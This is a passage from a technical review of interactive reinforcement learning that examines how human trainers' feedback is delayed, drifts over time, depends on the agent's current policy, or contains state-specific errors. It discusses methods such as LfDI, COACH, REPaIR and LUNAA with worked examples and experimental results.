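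People rewarded or punished a larger share of the adaptive dog's steps when it moved slowly. Peng and colleagues suggest that people had more time to respond or felt less nervous. But the study didn't measure how many labels were applied to the wrong action, so it can't show whether slowing down reduced errors caused by delay. Of the 87% of people who had a preference, 73% chose the constant-speed dog, which they found easier to predict or control.

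### Experiments that stop the clock

Pausing the agent until the trainer responds removes the problem of reaction time. Simulations such as those of Griffith and colleagues do this automatically, because the program labels each action before the agent takes the next. Some studies with people also avoided it. Cederborg and colleagues paused Pac-Man after each move, Moreira and colleagues gave trainers no time limit, and participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* rated recordings.

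These designs don't show how much accuracy people lose when the agent keeps moving, or what mistakes they make because they are rushed. The designs can also make a method that doesn't correct for delay look as good as one that does.

Pausing for feedback can also change the trainer's judgement. If Bowling stopped after each throw until the trainer gave feedback, she would have to judge the throw before she knew how many pins it would knock down. Her labels would be matched to the right action but might be less accurate.

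### Delay in recent work

Researchers still often assume a delay instead of measuring it for each person. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used one constant delay for all 50 participants. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused those participants' scores to address a different problem, which is that people judge the same behavior differently as training goes on. It took ten consecutive scores at a time, covering five seconds, and compared every pair, counting differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties.

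Comparing scores that are close in time can cancel out a slow change in a trainer's standards, but it doesn't correct for a delay. If every score arrives a second late, both scores in a pair refer to earlier behavior, and the agent may prefer the wrong behavior. The method therefore depends on correcting the delay accurately before comparing scores.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied people who supervised a simulated car and took over when it drove badly. The agent learned by imitating how they drove after taking over. The researchers asked people to take over later as the agent improved, to simulate growing trust. People also took over late without being asked to, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

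Because people are often poor at giving exact numbers, Zhu and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 4 after each takeover. A 1 meant the car had made a minor mistake, and a 4 meant it had crashed or the person could no longer prevent a crash. The scale measures how bad the situation had become, not how many seconds had passed.

Their method, LfDI (Learning from Delayed Intervention), uses the ratings to compare stretches of driving. If someone takes over when her tolerance is 3, the stretch before the takeover must have been worse than any stretch she let pass when her tolerance was 3 or lower. The agent estimates the cost of each action from many such comparisons and learns to avoid actions with high costs.

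On a simulated highway, 34% of LfDI's drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, an older method that ignores lateness. Part of this gain came from extra unsupervised driving, without which LfDI's rate was 50%. When the researchers replaced people's ratings with the lateness they had asked for, LfDI's rate was 58%. At an intersection, the two methods' rates were much closer, at 40% and 45%. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people did the supervising, so these figures are weak evidence of how much delay varies between trainers.

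To test the effect of delay more precisely, they used a simulated expert to supervise a walking humanoid. With the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers had little delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay.

Moving the data back in time would not fully repair this loss. The perfect trainer's judgements were all correct and only mistimed, but a driver who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows the agent how to avoid the tree, not how to stay on the road.

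Delay may also change within a session. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes an earlier study by the same team, which found that people tended to correct a robot earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when it appeared more competent. Zhu and colleagues expected people to wait longer as they came to trust the agent. Both could be true in different tasks. Either way, a delay measured at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

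## Feedback that changes during training: Cobot and the virtual dog

The standard oracle's L and C stay the same throughout training, but people's feedback changed over time in two studies, one of an agent in an online text world and one of a virtual dog.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, where users talk and act by typing commands. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that joined these users and learned from their feedback. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives a fuller account.

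Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as keeping quiet, suggesting a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a local game in which everyone who shares a feeling says so. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted gestures such as hugs and spanks as weaker signals. Cobot credited all this feedback to the action it had chosen most recently. Because it also answered users' questions, some rewards meant for an answer went to an unrelated action.

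Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. Over five months it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback 594 times.

### Why the feedback fell

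Cobot's average reward fell as training continued. This would normally mean that an agent was getting worse, but Isbell and colleagues suggest two other explanations. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and often grew irritated with features they had once enjoyed, so their wishes may have changed. Alternatively, satisfied users may have seen no need to keep praising Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake.

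The best evidence for satisfaction comes from User M and another keen trainer, User S. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M 99% of the time. For User S, it learned to comment on the social scene 38% of the time, compared with 11% by random choice. These policies matched the rewards each user had given, and Cobot's behavior shifted towards each user's policy when that user was present. Yet both users gave less feedback over time.

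Satisfied trainers would be expected to produce this decline, but so would two people who had become bored. A simple change of mind is less likely, because the total amount of feedback, counting positive and negative alike, also fell. If users had merely switched from praise to punishment, that total would have stayed about the same.

Satisfaction probably doesn't explain the change in feedback from most of the other trainers. The policies Cobot learned for them remained close to random, so it can't have been doing what they wanted unless they had no strong preferences. They had probably lost interest.

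User O seemed to get bored with roll calls, disliking them most when there had recently been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot tracked recent roll calls, so it could learn this preference. An agent that didn't track them would receive reward for an action one day and punishment for it the next, and might treat User O as unreliable.

Other research gives more support to the satisfaction explanation. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainers gave less feedback over time but more when the agent made mistakes. Trainers who were just tired would be unlikely to respond to mistakes this way.

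If trainers stop giving feedback because they are satisfied, an agent should not treat their silence as a loss of reward. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two simple learners on the virtual dog task. One, inspired by Cobot, counted silence as a reward of zero, so an action's value fell back towards zero once the trainer stopped praising it. The other ignored silence, as did this version of SABL. The Cobot-like learner reached a fully correct policy in 19% of sessions, the other simple learner in 17% and SABL in 53%. Counting silence as zero did no visible harm, perhaps because the sessions were much shorter than Cobot's five months. SABL's advantage probably came from treating labels as evidence instead of averaging them as numbers.

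### Trainers who switch strategies

Loftin and colleagues had found that some people mainly reward, many both reward and punish, and a few mainly punish or give very little feedback. Part of this variation comes from the trainer's background. In their first study with volunteers, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones. Changing the agent's appearance from a dog to a robot, or from a snake to an arrow, did not significantly change the strategies paid workers used.

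To see whether people changed strategy, the researchers split each of the 227 volunteer sessions in half. In 198 of them, the trainer used the same strategy in both halves. The most common change, in 12 sessions, was from mainly rewarding to a balanced strategy. The researchers suggest that these trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to preserve what it had learned.

Such switches were uncommon, but they change what silence means. I-SABL infers a single strategy from the whole session, so it would mix the meanings from before and after a switch. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for such changes.

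The figure of 198 probably also understates how much people changed. The classification depends only on whether a trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and, separately, to more than half of the incorrect ones. A trainer who went from responding to 95% of correct actions to 55% would stay in the same category.

### The same step from three different dogs

Both tiredness and satisfaction can reduce how much feedback people give, so MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) looked for a change that tiredness alone would not explain. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, they tested whether people would praise or criticize the same action depending on the agent's earlier behavior.

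Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After each step, participants gave feedback with a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

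Each participant watched three attempts from the same starting point. The dog's behavior was fixed in advance, whatever feedback people gave. The first two attempts varied across participants, but in the third every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step.

| Condition | First two attempts | Mean feedback on the first step of the third | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
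| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had previously been bad and criticize it otherwise. Feedback in the improving condition differed significantly from feedback in each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but their means, standard deviations and test results are consistent with roughly 15 to 20 in each condition.

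The difference between conditions is large and doesn't depend on how long people had been training, but it has more than one possible cause. Participants in the steady condition had already seen the dog take the detour twice, and they may have criticized it for ignoring their feedback. The words "bad", "alright" and "good" could also have set their expectations before training began. Either way, a label that depends only on the state and the action would miss part of what they were responding to.

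This matters for C, because praising a bad dog for taking the detour would count as an error when a shorter safe route exists. Some of what looks like too much praise in other studies might therefore be praise for improvement.

### Feedback as a judgement of improvement

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls feedback policy-independent if it depends only on the quality of the chosen action, as TAMER assumes. Policy-dependent feedback also depends on how the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues modeled it with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior:

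A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action.

As an invented example, suppose the dog's first step commits it to one of the three routes. The route through the green squares is worth 0 points, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. If the dog always walks through the green squares, V is 0, so the detour has an advantage of 6 and deserves praise. If the dog always takes the shortest safe route, V is 10, and the same detour has an advantage of −4.

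The advantage also shrinks as the agent learns. If a dog takes the shortest route half the time and walks through the green squares the other half, V is 5 and the shortest route has an advantage of 5. Once the dog always takes the shortest route, that route's advantage is zero. A trainer who follows this model will stop praising good behavior when it becomes normal, as a satisfied Cobot user might.

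The results fit the idea of praise for improvement better than they fit this exact formula. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, yet people in the steady condition gave −18.3 on average. This feedback was also no more positive than the feedback for the dog that had become worse. People may have been comparing the dog with the progress they expected by then, as well as with its past behavior.

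MacGlashan and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans). The pole-balancing method that Wout and colleagues tested has the same acronym but is a different algorithm. In an actor-critic algorithm, one part chooses actions and another estimates whether they turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the second part with the trainer's feedback, f:

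new θ = old θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The term π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more updates. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy unchanged. With the type of policy and the learning rate (0.05) used in the simulations, feedback of 6 on one of three equally likely actions would raise its probability from 33% to about 40%.

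The proof that COACH converges to a locally optimal policy requires the trainer's feedback to equal, on average, the action's Q-value minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. V(s) is one such amount, but others work too. COACH could therefore still converge if a trainer was disappointed with a steady dog and lowered the feedback for every action by the same amount. The experiment doesn't establish whether people do this, because the published comparison covers only one step. Trainers would also need to know the agent's policy, which they have to guess from its behavior.

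### Matching the algorithm to the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a larger version of the dog's grid, where a program supplied one of three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first; reasonable once feedback could affect earlier actions |
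| A fixed judgement of each action | Poor, because it avoided finishing | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement over the current policy | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. None of the simulated trainers made mistakes, so TAMER's failures under the third kind of feedback came entirely from misinterpreting correct feedback. A designer who saw TAMER struggle with a real person might wrongly blame the person's errors and discount their feedback.

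A robot experiment by the same team shows how praise that weakens over time can make TAMER abandon the behavior being praised. They first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw a ball. Later they rewarded it once for the same behavior, and it started moving forward. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 4 for moving. If a single reward of 1 moves the prediction for staying halfway towards 1, it falls to 3, and moving now has the higher prediction. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

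COACH learned all five behaviors the team tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the kind of feedback COACH was designed for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either algorithm would perform with untrained users.

Later work by a team that included Michael Littman, one of COACH's designers, also qualified the algorithm's guarantee. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage function. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. This result concerns the algorithm, so it doesn't affect the finding that people's feedback depends on the agent's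 policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks as Deep COACH. Li and colleagues later adapted this method to cope with 40% noise. They tested it with an oracle that gave policy-independent feedback, although Deep COACH was designed for policy-dependent feedback.

### How general is the effect?

Other studies partly support the idea that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two virtual animal-training experiments that people used feedback to comment on actions, not as reward for the learner to maximize. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues argued that people's teaching depends on what they expect of the learner, which would be consistent with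 policy-dependent feedback. However, Loftin and colleagues cite research in which trainers' feedback differed little whether they thought the agent could learn or believed they were critiquing a fixed performance. Perhaps people adjust their feedback only when they can see the agent's behavior change.

Ji and Chen proposed in 2025 that trainers initially praise an agent for trying but later expect it to pursue the goal. To check this, they used a neural network to group similar stretches of behavior from real training sessions. In the tasks that needed longer planning and more exploration, people gave quite different scores to behavior the network had grouped together. Rising standards could explain this, but so could delayed or careless scoring. The network might also have grouped behavior that people could tell apart.

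*Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) found little change over time in trainers who taught robots through a language model. Between the first and second halves of the experiments, participants' success rates with the original model changed by an average of −0.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.3%. People who did well in the first half also tended to do well in the second. But the participants had practiced beforehand, and this comparison used the same untuned model in both halves. Policy-dependent feedback wouldn't be expected to drift if the agent's policy doesn't change. The study also measured success at teaching, so it could have missed a change in standards that didn't affect the outcome.

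Trainers can apparently also become more generous or stricter for reasons unrelated to the agent's progress. In the 2023 study by Yu, Aronson and colleagues, many people's average ratings shifted when they judged the same robot clips a second time.

The evidence that feedback depends on an agent's policy still relies heavily on the 2017 experiment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites it for this claim and suggests that the same might apply to other signals that depend on current behavior.

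### A trainer who gets worse, or only stricter

In this invented example, a trainer is right 90% of the time in the first half of a session and 50% of the time in the second. Her average is 70%, as in the earlier examples, and the agent uses Advise with C fixed at 0.7.

At first, the agent gives her labels too little weight. Two "right" labels for a move should raise the probability that the move is good to about 99%, but the agent raises it to only 84%. In the second half, her labels are no better than coin tosses, so two "right" labels should leave the probability at 50%, but the agent still raises it to 84%.

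The late labels can also cancel out the early ones. Suppose the trainer gives a good move three "right" labels in the first half, enough to justify being more than 99% sure that the move is good, and five more labels in the second. In about 19% of such cases, at least four of the five late labels will be "wrong", which lowers the agent's estimate to 50% or less.

An agent that could tell when her accuracy changed could use the early labels at C = 0.9 and ignore the rest. It would get about 0.53 bits from each early label and none from the late ones, an average of 0.27 bits per label. That is more than twice the 0.12 bits per label it would get from a trainer who is right 70% of the time throughout.

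It could try to do so by checking her last 20 labels against what it has learned from rewards. Even if it could check them perfectly, a trainer who was guessing would appear at least 70% accurate about 6% of the time. Checking more labels would be more reliable but would take longer to detect a change. Most of Cobot's trainers would have stopped before giving even 20 labels.

Now suppose the second trainer, who is teaching the virtual dog, only becomes stricter. In the first half of the session, she wants to praise the detour because it avoids the green squares. In the second half, she wants to criticize it because the dog should now take the shortest route. In both halves, 50% of the dog's moves are steps on the detour, and the rest are steps she would judge the same way under any standard. She presses the wrong key 10% of the time throughout.

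By her own standards, she is right 90% of the time throughout, but her recorded accuracy depends on whether the researchers' answer key counts the detour as correct. If it does, her recorded accuracy is 90% in the first half. In the second half she matches the key on 90% of the other moves but only 10% of the detour steps, so it falls to 50%. The trainer who really got worse has the same figures. If the key counts only the shortest route as correct, the figures are reversed and she seems to improve from 50% to 90%.

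The agent should discount the late labels of the trainer who has started guessing, but give more weight to the stricter trainer's late labels, because they reflect what she wants now. Advise would do neither, because it gives old and new labels the same weight.

Asking for a second judgement of the same moves late in the session could help distinguish them. If errors are independent, the guessing trainer will agree with herself 50% of the time and the stricter one 82%. But a trainer who has come to misunderstand part of the task may also agree with herself, so the agent would still need its own rewards to check whether her new standard leads to better results.

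## Errors concentrated in particular states: REPaIR and LUNAA

A trainer can be reliable in most situations but always wrong in a few, for instance because she has misunderstood one part of the task. REPaIR, for feedback, and LUNAA, for action advice, try to find these situations so that the agent can distrust her only there.

### A trainer who repeats her mistakes

In this invented example, the agent chooses between four actions in each of eight squares of the nine-square board, which makes 32 state-action pairs. A trainer misjudges about ten of these pairs (30%) and gives the same feedback every time the agent repeats one. If the agent tries all pairs equally often, the trainer's feedback is right about 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples.

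Suppose the agent uses Advise with C = 0.7 and collects five labels for each pair. The five labels always agree, so the agent becomes almost certain of her answer:

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986

Its confidence is 98.6% for every pair, but it is wrong about 30% of them. The table compares the trainer whose errors were concentrated in particular states with the trainer whose errors were random.

| Labels per pair | Advise's confidence when all labels agree | Pairs with a wrong majority, random errors | Pairs with a wrong majority, repeated errors |
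|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 16% | 30% |
| 15 | Almost 100% | 5% | 30% |
| 25 | Almost 100% | Less than 2% | 30% |

Lowering C doesn't solve the problem. With C at about 0.54, five matching labels would give the correct confidence of 70%, but one label would give only 54% and ten would give 84%. The agent should instead count all her labels for a pair as one. That rule would discard most of the information from a trainer whose errors are random.

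An agent could tell the two trainers apart by asking each to judge the same pairs twice. The trainer with random errors would change her answer on 42% of the pairs, and the consistent trainer never would. But the agent still wouldn't know which ten pairs the consistent trainer had misjudged. If it did, it could reverse those labels and get one bit from each pair instead of 0.12 bits.

Real trainers probably fall between these extremes. Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may repeat a misjudgement, so treating their labels as independent is only an approximation. Late feedback also clusters errors just after the agent changes its behavior, but moving the labels back in time corrects these errors.

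### REPaIR: checking feedback against results

REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) checks a trainer's feedback against the rewards the agent goes on to earn. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a person who doesn't understand how far a robot arm's joints can bend. Most of her feedback would be sound, but near the limits of the joints she might praise an efficient path that the arm can't safely follow.

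For each action in each state, REPaIR remembers the highest total reward of any attempt that included the action. It then rescales these best totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

score = (best total for this action − lowest best total) / (highest best total − lowest best total)

Trust in a "right" label equals this score, and trust in a "wrong" label equals 1 minus the score. REPaIR keeps a label if trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. The agent then learns from the revised feedback using its usual method, such as policy shaping.

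REPaIR uses the best total rather than the average because a good action may be followed by a blunder, which would lower the good action's average. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reason that an action can't have been catastrophic if it led to one of the highest totals.

The nine-square board shows what this measure can detect. A perfect attempt earns −2, one bump into a wall lowers the total to −3, and one step away from the goal lowers it to −4. The table shows the results for the two thresholds the researchers used with policy shaping, 0.05 and 0.35, once the agent has explored enough to find the best total for every action.

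| Action | Best total | Score | If the trainer's label is "right" | If the trainer's label is "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | 1 | Keep | Reverse |
| Into a wall | −3 | 0.5 | Keep | Keep |
| Away from the goal | −4 | 0 | Reverse | Keep |

REPaIR would correct every mistake about moving towards or away from the goal, but it would keep mistaken praise for walking into a wall. Ten of the 32 pairs are bumps into walls, so if the trainer's ten mistakes were spread evenly, REPaIR would leave about three uncorrected.

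The filter works less well early in training. Suppose the best totals so far range from −14 to −2, and the best attempt that included a certain good move earned −10. The move would score 0.33, so REPaIR would discard correct praise for it. The agent needs feedback most at this stage but has the least experience to check it against. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't know for certain which feedback is correct until it has learned the true values of its actions, and by then it no longer needs the correction.

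### Why the reward must be correct

REPaIR relies on the task's rewards being correct. If a designer put the reward in the wrong corner of the board, the agent would earn the highest total reward by going there, and REPaIR would reverse the labels of a trainer who was pointing to the correct corner. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to argue that an agent with an imperfect trainer and no other reliable information can't determine what behavior people want.

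They consider this requirement modest because the reward can be sparse. A designer may only need to reward reaching the goal, penalize a few states the agent should avoid, and perhaps add a small penalty for each step. Such a reward is easy to write but slow to learn from, and the trainer's feedback guides the agent on the way to the goal.

This requirement rules out the check for TAMER in its original form, which ignores the task's rewards, and for CANDERE-COACH, whose agent never sees them. Even a correct reward may leave out something the trainer cares about. If she criticizes a robot for swinging its arm too close to people, and the reward depends only on speed, REPaIR may treat her criticism as an error.

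### Wrong feedback in randomly chosen states

In the simulation, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It could add or remove one object at a time. It earned 100 points for ending with the right numbers, lost 10 for ending with the wrong ones, and lost 1 for every other action. A program that could identify the correct actions gave the feedback. The researchers varied the share of states that received correct feedback from 0 to 100% in steps of 20. They chose these states at random and made all feedback wrong in the rest.

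The researchers added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two combinations of TAMER with ordinary reward learning. TAMER-P follows the trainer's preferred action with probability p, a form of control sharing. TAMER-W adds the trainer's feedback, weighted by w, to the agent's Q-values when it chooses an action, a form of action biasing. All three methods need a setting for how much to trust the trainer. The researchers kept this setting at 0.8 with REPaIR. Without REPaIR, they tried ten settings of each method, since a designer wouldn't know the trainer's quality in advance.

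The table shows against how many of the ten settings REPaIR did significantly better, about the same or significantly worse, in that order.

| States with correct feedback | Policy shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 1 / 4 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 |
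| 80% | 5 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues summarize these results by saying that REPaIR matched or improved performance in 83% of cases for each TAMER method and 100% for policy shaping. Each case is one of the six levels of feedback quality, and it counts as a success if REPaIR did at least as well as more than half of the settings. The 83% therefore refers to five of the six levels, not to the share of errors REPaIR corrected or how often agents succeeded.

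The trainer in the invented example falls between the 60% and 80% rows. In those rows, REPaIR improved on half of the policy shaping settings but did not significantly improve on any TAMER-P setting. Its most impressive improvements came when 40% of states had correct feedback. But the ten settings didn't include an agent without a trainer, and the researchers report that REPaIR beat such an agent only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback (80% for TAMER-P). When the trainer was wrong in most states, REPaIR mainly limited the harm, and ignoring her feedback would have worked about as well.

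The researchers also found that matching trust to the trainer's actual quality gave the best results. REPaIR is therefore most useful to a designer who does not know how good the trainer will be. Its thresholds still need tuning for each task and learning method, but not for each trainer.

The simulated errors were repeated but did not form a meaningful pattern. Someone who thought the first bin needed five objects would make related mistakes in every state where it held four or five. REPaIR checks each pair separately, so it would have to identify each mistake from experience. The researchers suggest that future versions could learn similarities between states and apply what they learned in one to another.

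### A camera as the trainer

In a later robot test, a mechanical arm learned to grasp a cup on a table by moving its gripper between 16 positions on a grid. An object detector connected to a camera, rather than a person, gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. The arm completely hid the cup from the camera in four positions and partly hid it in two others. In those six positions, the detector could give negative feedback even when the gripper moved closer to the cup.

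Across 40 attempts, policy shaping with REPaIR earned an average total of about 1,788 points. Without it, policy shaping earned 1,680 when C was 0.8 and 1,027 when C was 0.2. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

The test provides a real example of errors that depend on the state, because the blocked view had an obvious physical cause. A person standing where the camera was might have the same problem, but she could also move her head or remember where the cup was. The detector's errors are therefore a poor estimate of a person's errors.

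### LUNAA: three signs of bad advice

*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Scherf, Turan and Koert, 2022) adapted REPaIR's idea to action advice. Its method, LUNAA (learning from unreliable action advice), uses three signals to calculate how far to trust each recommendation in each state.

The first signal is consistency, which measures how often the trainer has recommended the same action in that state, using at most her last ten recommendations:

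consistency = max(0, (share of recommendations for this action − 0.5) / 0.5)

An action she recommends every time scores 1, one she recommends seven times out of ten scores 0.4, and one she recommends half the time or less scores 0. A trainer can score low even when she isn't confused. If she knows that east and north are equally good and alternates between them, both score 0.

The second signal is retrospective optimality, which is REPaIR's score applied to advised actions. The third, which also ranges from 0 to 1, is based on behavioral cues that might show the trainer is unsure, such as a slow response or an uneasy face. Unlike the other two, it could reveal bad advice the first time the trainer gives it.

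LUNAA uses the lowest of the three signals as its trust in the advice, so one low signal is enough to reduce trust. The agent's confidence in its own policy grows over time at the same rate in every state. The agent rejects a recommendation with a probability equal to 1 minus trust or this self-confidence, whichever is higher. For example, if the signals are 1, 0.9 and 0.3 and self-confidence is 0.2, the agent rejects the advice 70% of the time and follows its own policy instead. It can't reverse the advice as REPaIR reverses a label, because ruling out the recommended action still leaves several others to choose from.

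LUNAA also learns to predict the trainer's advice, so the agent can keep using it when she is silent. This makes the trust calculation more important, because a repeated mistake could otherwise influence the agent long after she stops advising.

### Bad advice in one square

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA with a simulated trainer on a four-by-five grid. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for stepping into a fire and lost 1 for every other step. The trainer advised the agent for the first 20 attempts and was right in every square except one. In one version, the advice in that square was inconsistent, chosen at random from the three wrong actions. In the other, it was always to go up.

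The comparison method trusted the trainer equally in all squares and relied more on the agent's own policy over time. Against inconsistent bad advice, the agent learned significantly faster with LUNAA's first two signals than with the comparison method or without a trainer. This is expected, because an action chosen a third of the time soon scores zero for consistency.

When the trainer kept making the same mistake in one square, the same two signals gave no significant advantage over the comparison method. Both methods were also significantly slower than learning without advice, even though the advice in every other square was good.

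Consistency can't detect such a mistake, because the trainer still scores 1. Retrospective optimality should in principle detect it, but Scherf and colleagues point out that this measure helps only after the agent has found a way to earn more than it does by following the advice. An agent that trusts the advice has little reason to look for a better way. The scale may also be a problem. If a wrong step adds only two moves, the best attempt that includes it can earn 2 points less than a perfect one. The scale can run from below −100 to nearly 100, so trust would fall by only about 1%.

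The researchers then added simulated behavioral cues to indicate how certain the trainer was. In the simulation, the trainer was uncertain when its advice was wrong. Certain advice got a value between 0.8 and 1, and uncertain advice got one between 0 and 0.2. The cues were misleading 5% of the time in each direction. With these cues, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the comparison method, LUNAA without cues, and an agent without advice.

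LUNAA's success depends on the assumptions that trainers are unsure when they are wrong and that a robot can detect their uncertainty. In tests, the agent still learned faster than without advice when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but it learned more slowly when half of the wrong advice looked certain.

### Sorting by color when weight matters

To see how people behave, Scherf and colleagues asked 28 participants, most with little experience of robots, to advise a robot arm that was sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could sense. The robot earned 10 points for each correctly sorted object and lost 10 for each mistake.

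In the first two parts of the experiment, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had labels in the same colors. Nobody told the participants how to sort, so they were likely to assume that color mattered. They could still give good advice on the other steps, such as going to an object before grasping it. They never learned whether the robot had sorted correctly in the first part, but found out after each attempt in the second.

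As the researchers intended, participants gave a higher share of wrong advice when they had to choose a box than at the other steps. The researchers then replayed the recorded advice to new agents, which learned significantly faster with LUNAA's first two signals than with the state-independent method. The gain was apparently modest, with medians of 4.6 and 5.3, probably in attempts before learning settled.

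These people presumably followed a consistent wrong rule, at least in the first part, yet LUNAA benefited even without behavioral cues. Each sorting mistake scored 20 points less than the right choice, which may have made it easier for retrospective optimality to detect than a short detour. The rule may also have looked inconsistent to the agent, whose description of a state included the weight on the arm but not the object's color. If heavy objects came in both colors, a person who always sorted by color would recommend different boxes in what the agent recorded as the same state.

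So whether an error is consistent depends partly on what the agent records. If the agent had recorded color, the same person would have scored much higher for consistency while being wrong just as often.

### Response times

In the first part of the experiment, people gave advice faster when choosing a box, where they were more often wrong, than on the other steps. The median response times were 1.60 and 1.81 seconds, a small but statistically significant difference. People probably had no doubt that blue objects belonged in the blue box. A robot that treated faster responses as more reliable would have trusted their advice slightly more in the states where it was more often wrong.

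In the second part, once people could see whether the sorting had worked, they became significantly slower at choosing a box than at advising on other steps, perhaps because the outcomes made them doubt their rule. The robot could then have used response time as a sign of possible error, but only because people had already seen signs of a mistake.

The third part made it easier for people to tell when they were unsure. They knew that the robot had to sort objects by weight into boxes for light, medium and heavy objects, but they didn't know the weight limits. They could see that some objects were full of feathers or stones, which were familiar from practice, while others held unfamiliar mixtures or amounts. The researchers chose the limits so that people's first guesses about the unfamiliar objects might be wrong.

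| Advice in the third part | Median response time |
|---|---|
| Choosing a box for a familiar object | 1.17 seconds |
| Steps other than choosing a box | 1.27 seconds |
| Choosing a box for an unfamiliar object | 2.56 seconds |

People took about twice as long over unfamiliar objects, and Scherf and colleagues conclude that response times clearly distinguished certain from uncertain advice. The group averages are convincing, but the certainty scores that LUNAA would use are less so, with a median of 0.83 for unfamiliar objects and 1.0 for the rest. In the simulation, uncertain advice scored between 0 and 0.2, and 0.83 would have counted as certain. If 0.83 were the lowest of the three signals, the robot would reject such advice only 17% of the time until its self-confidence rose above 0.83.

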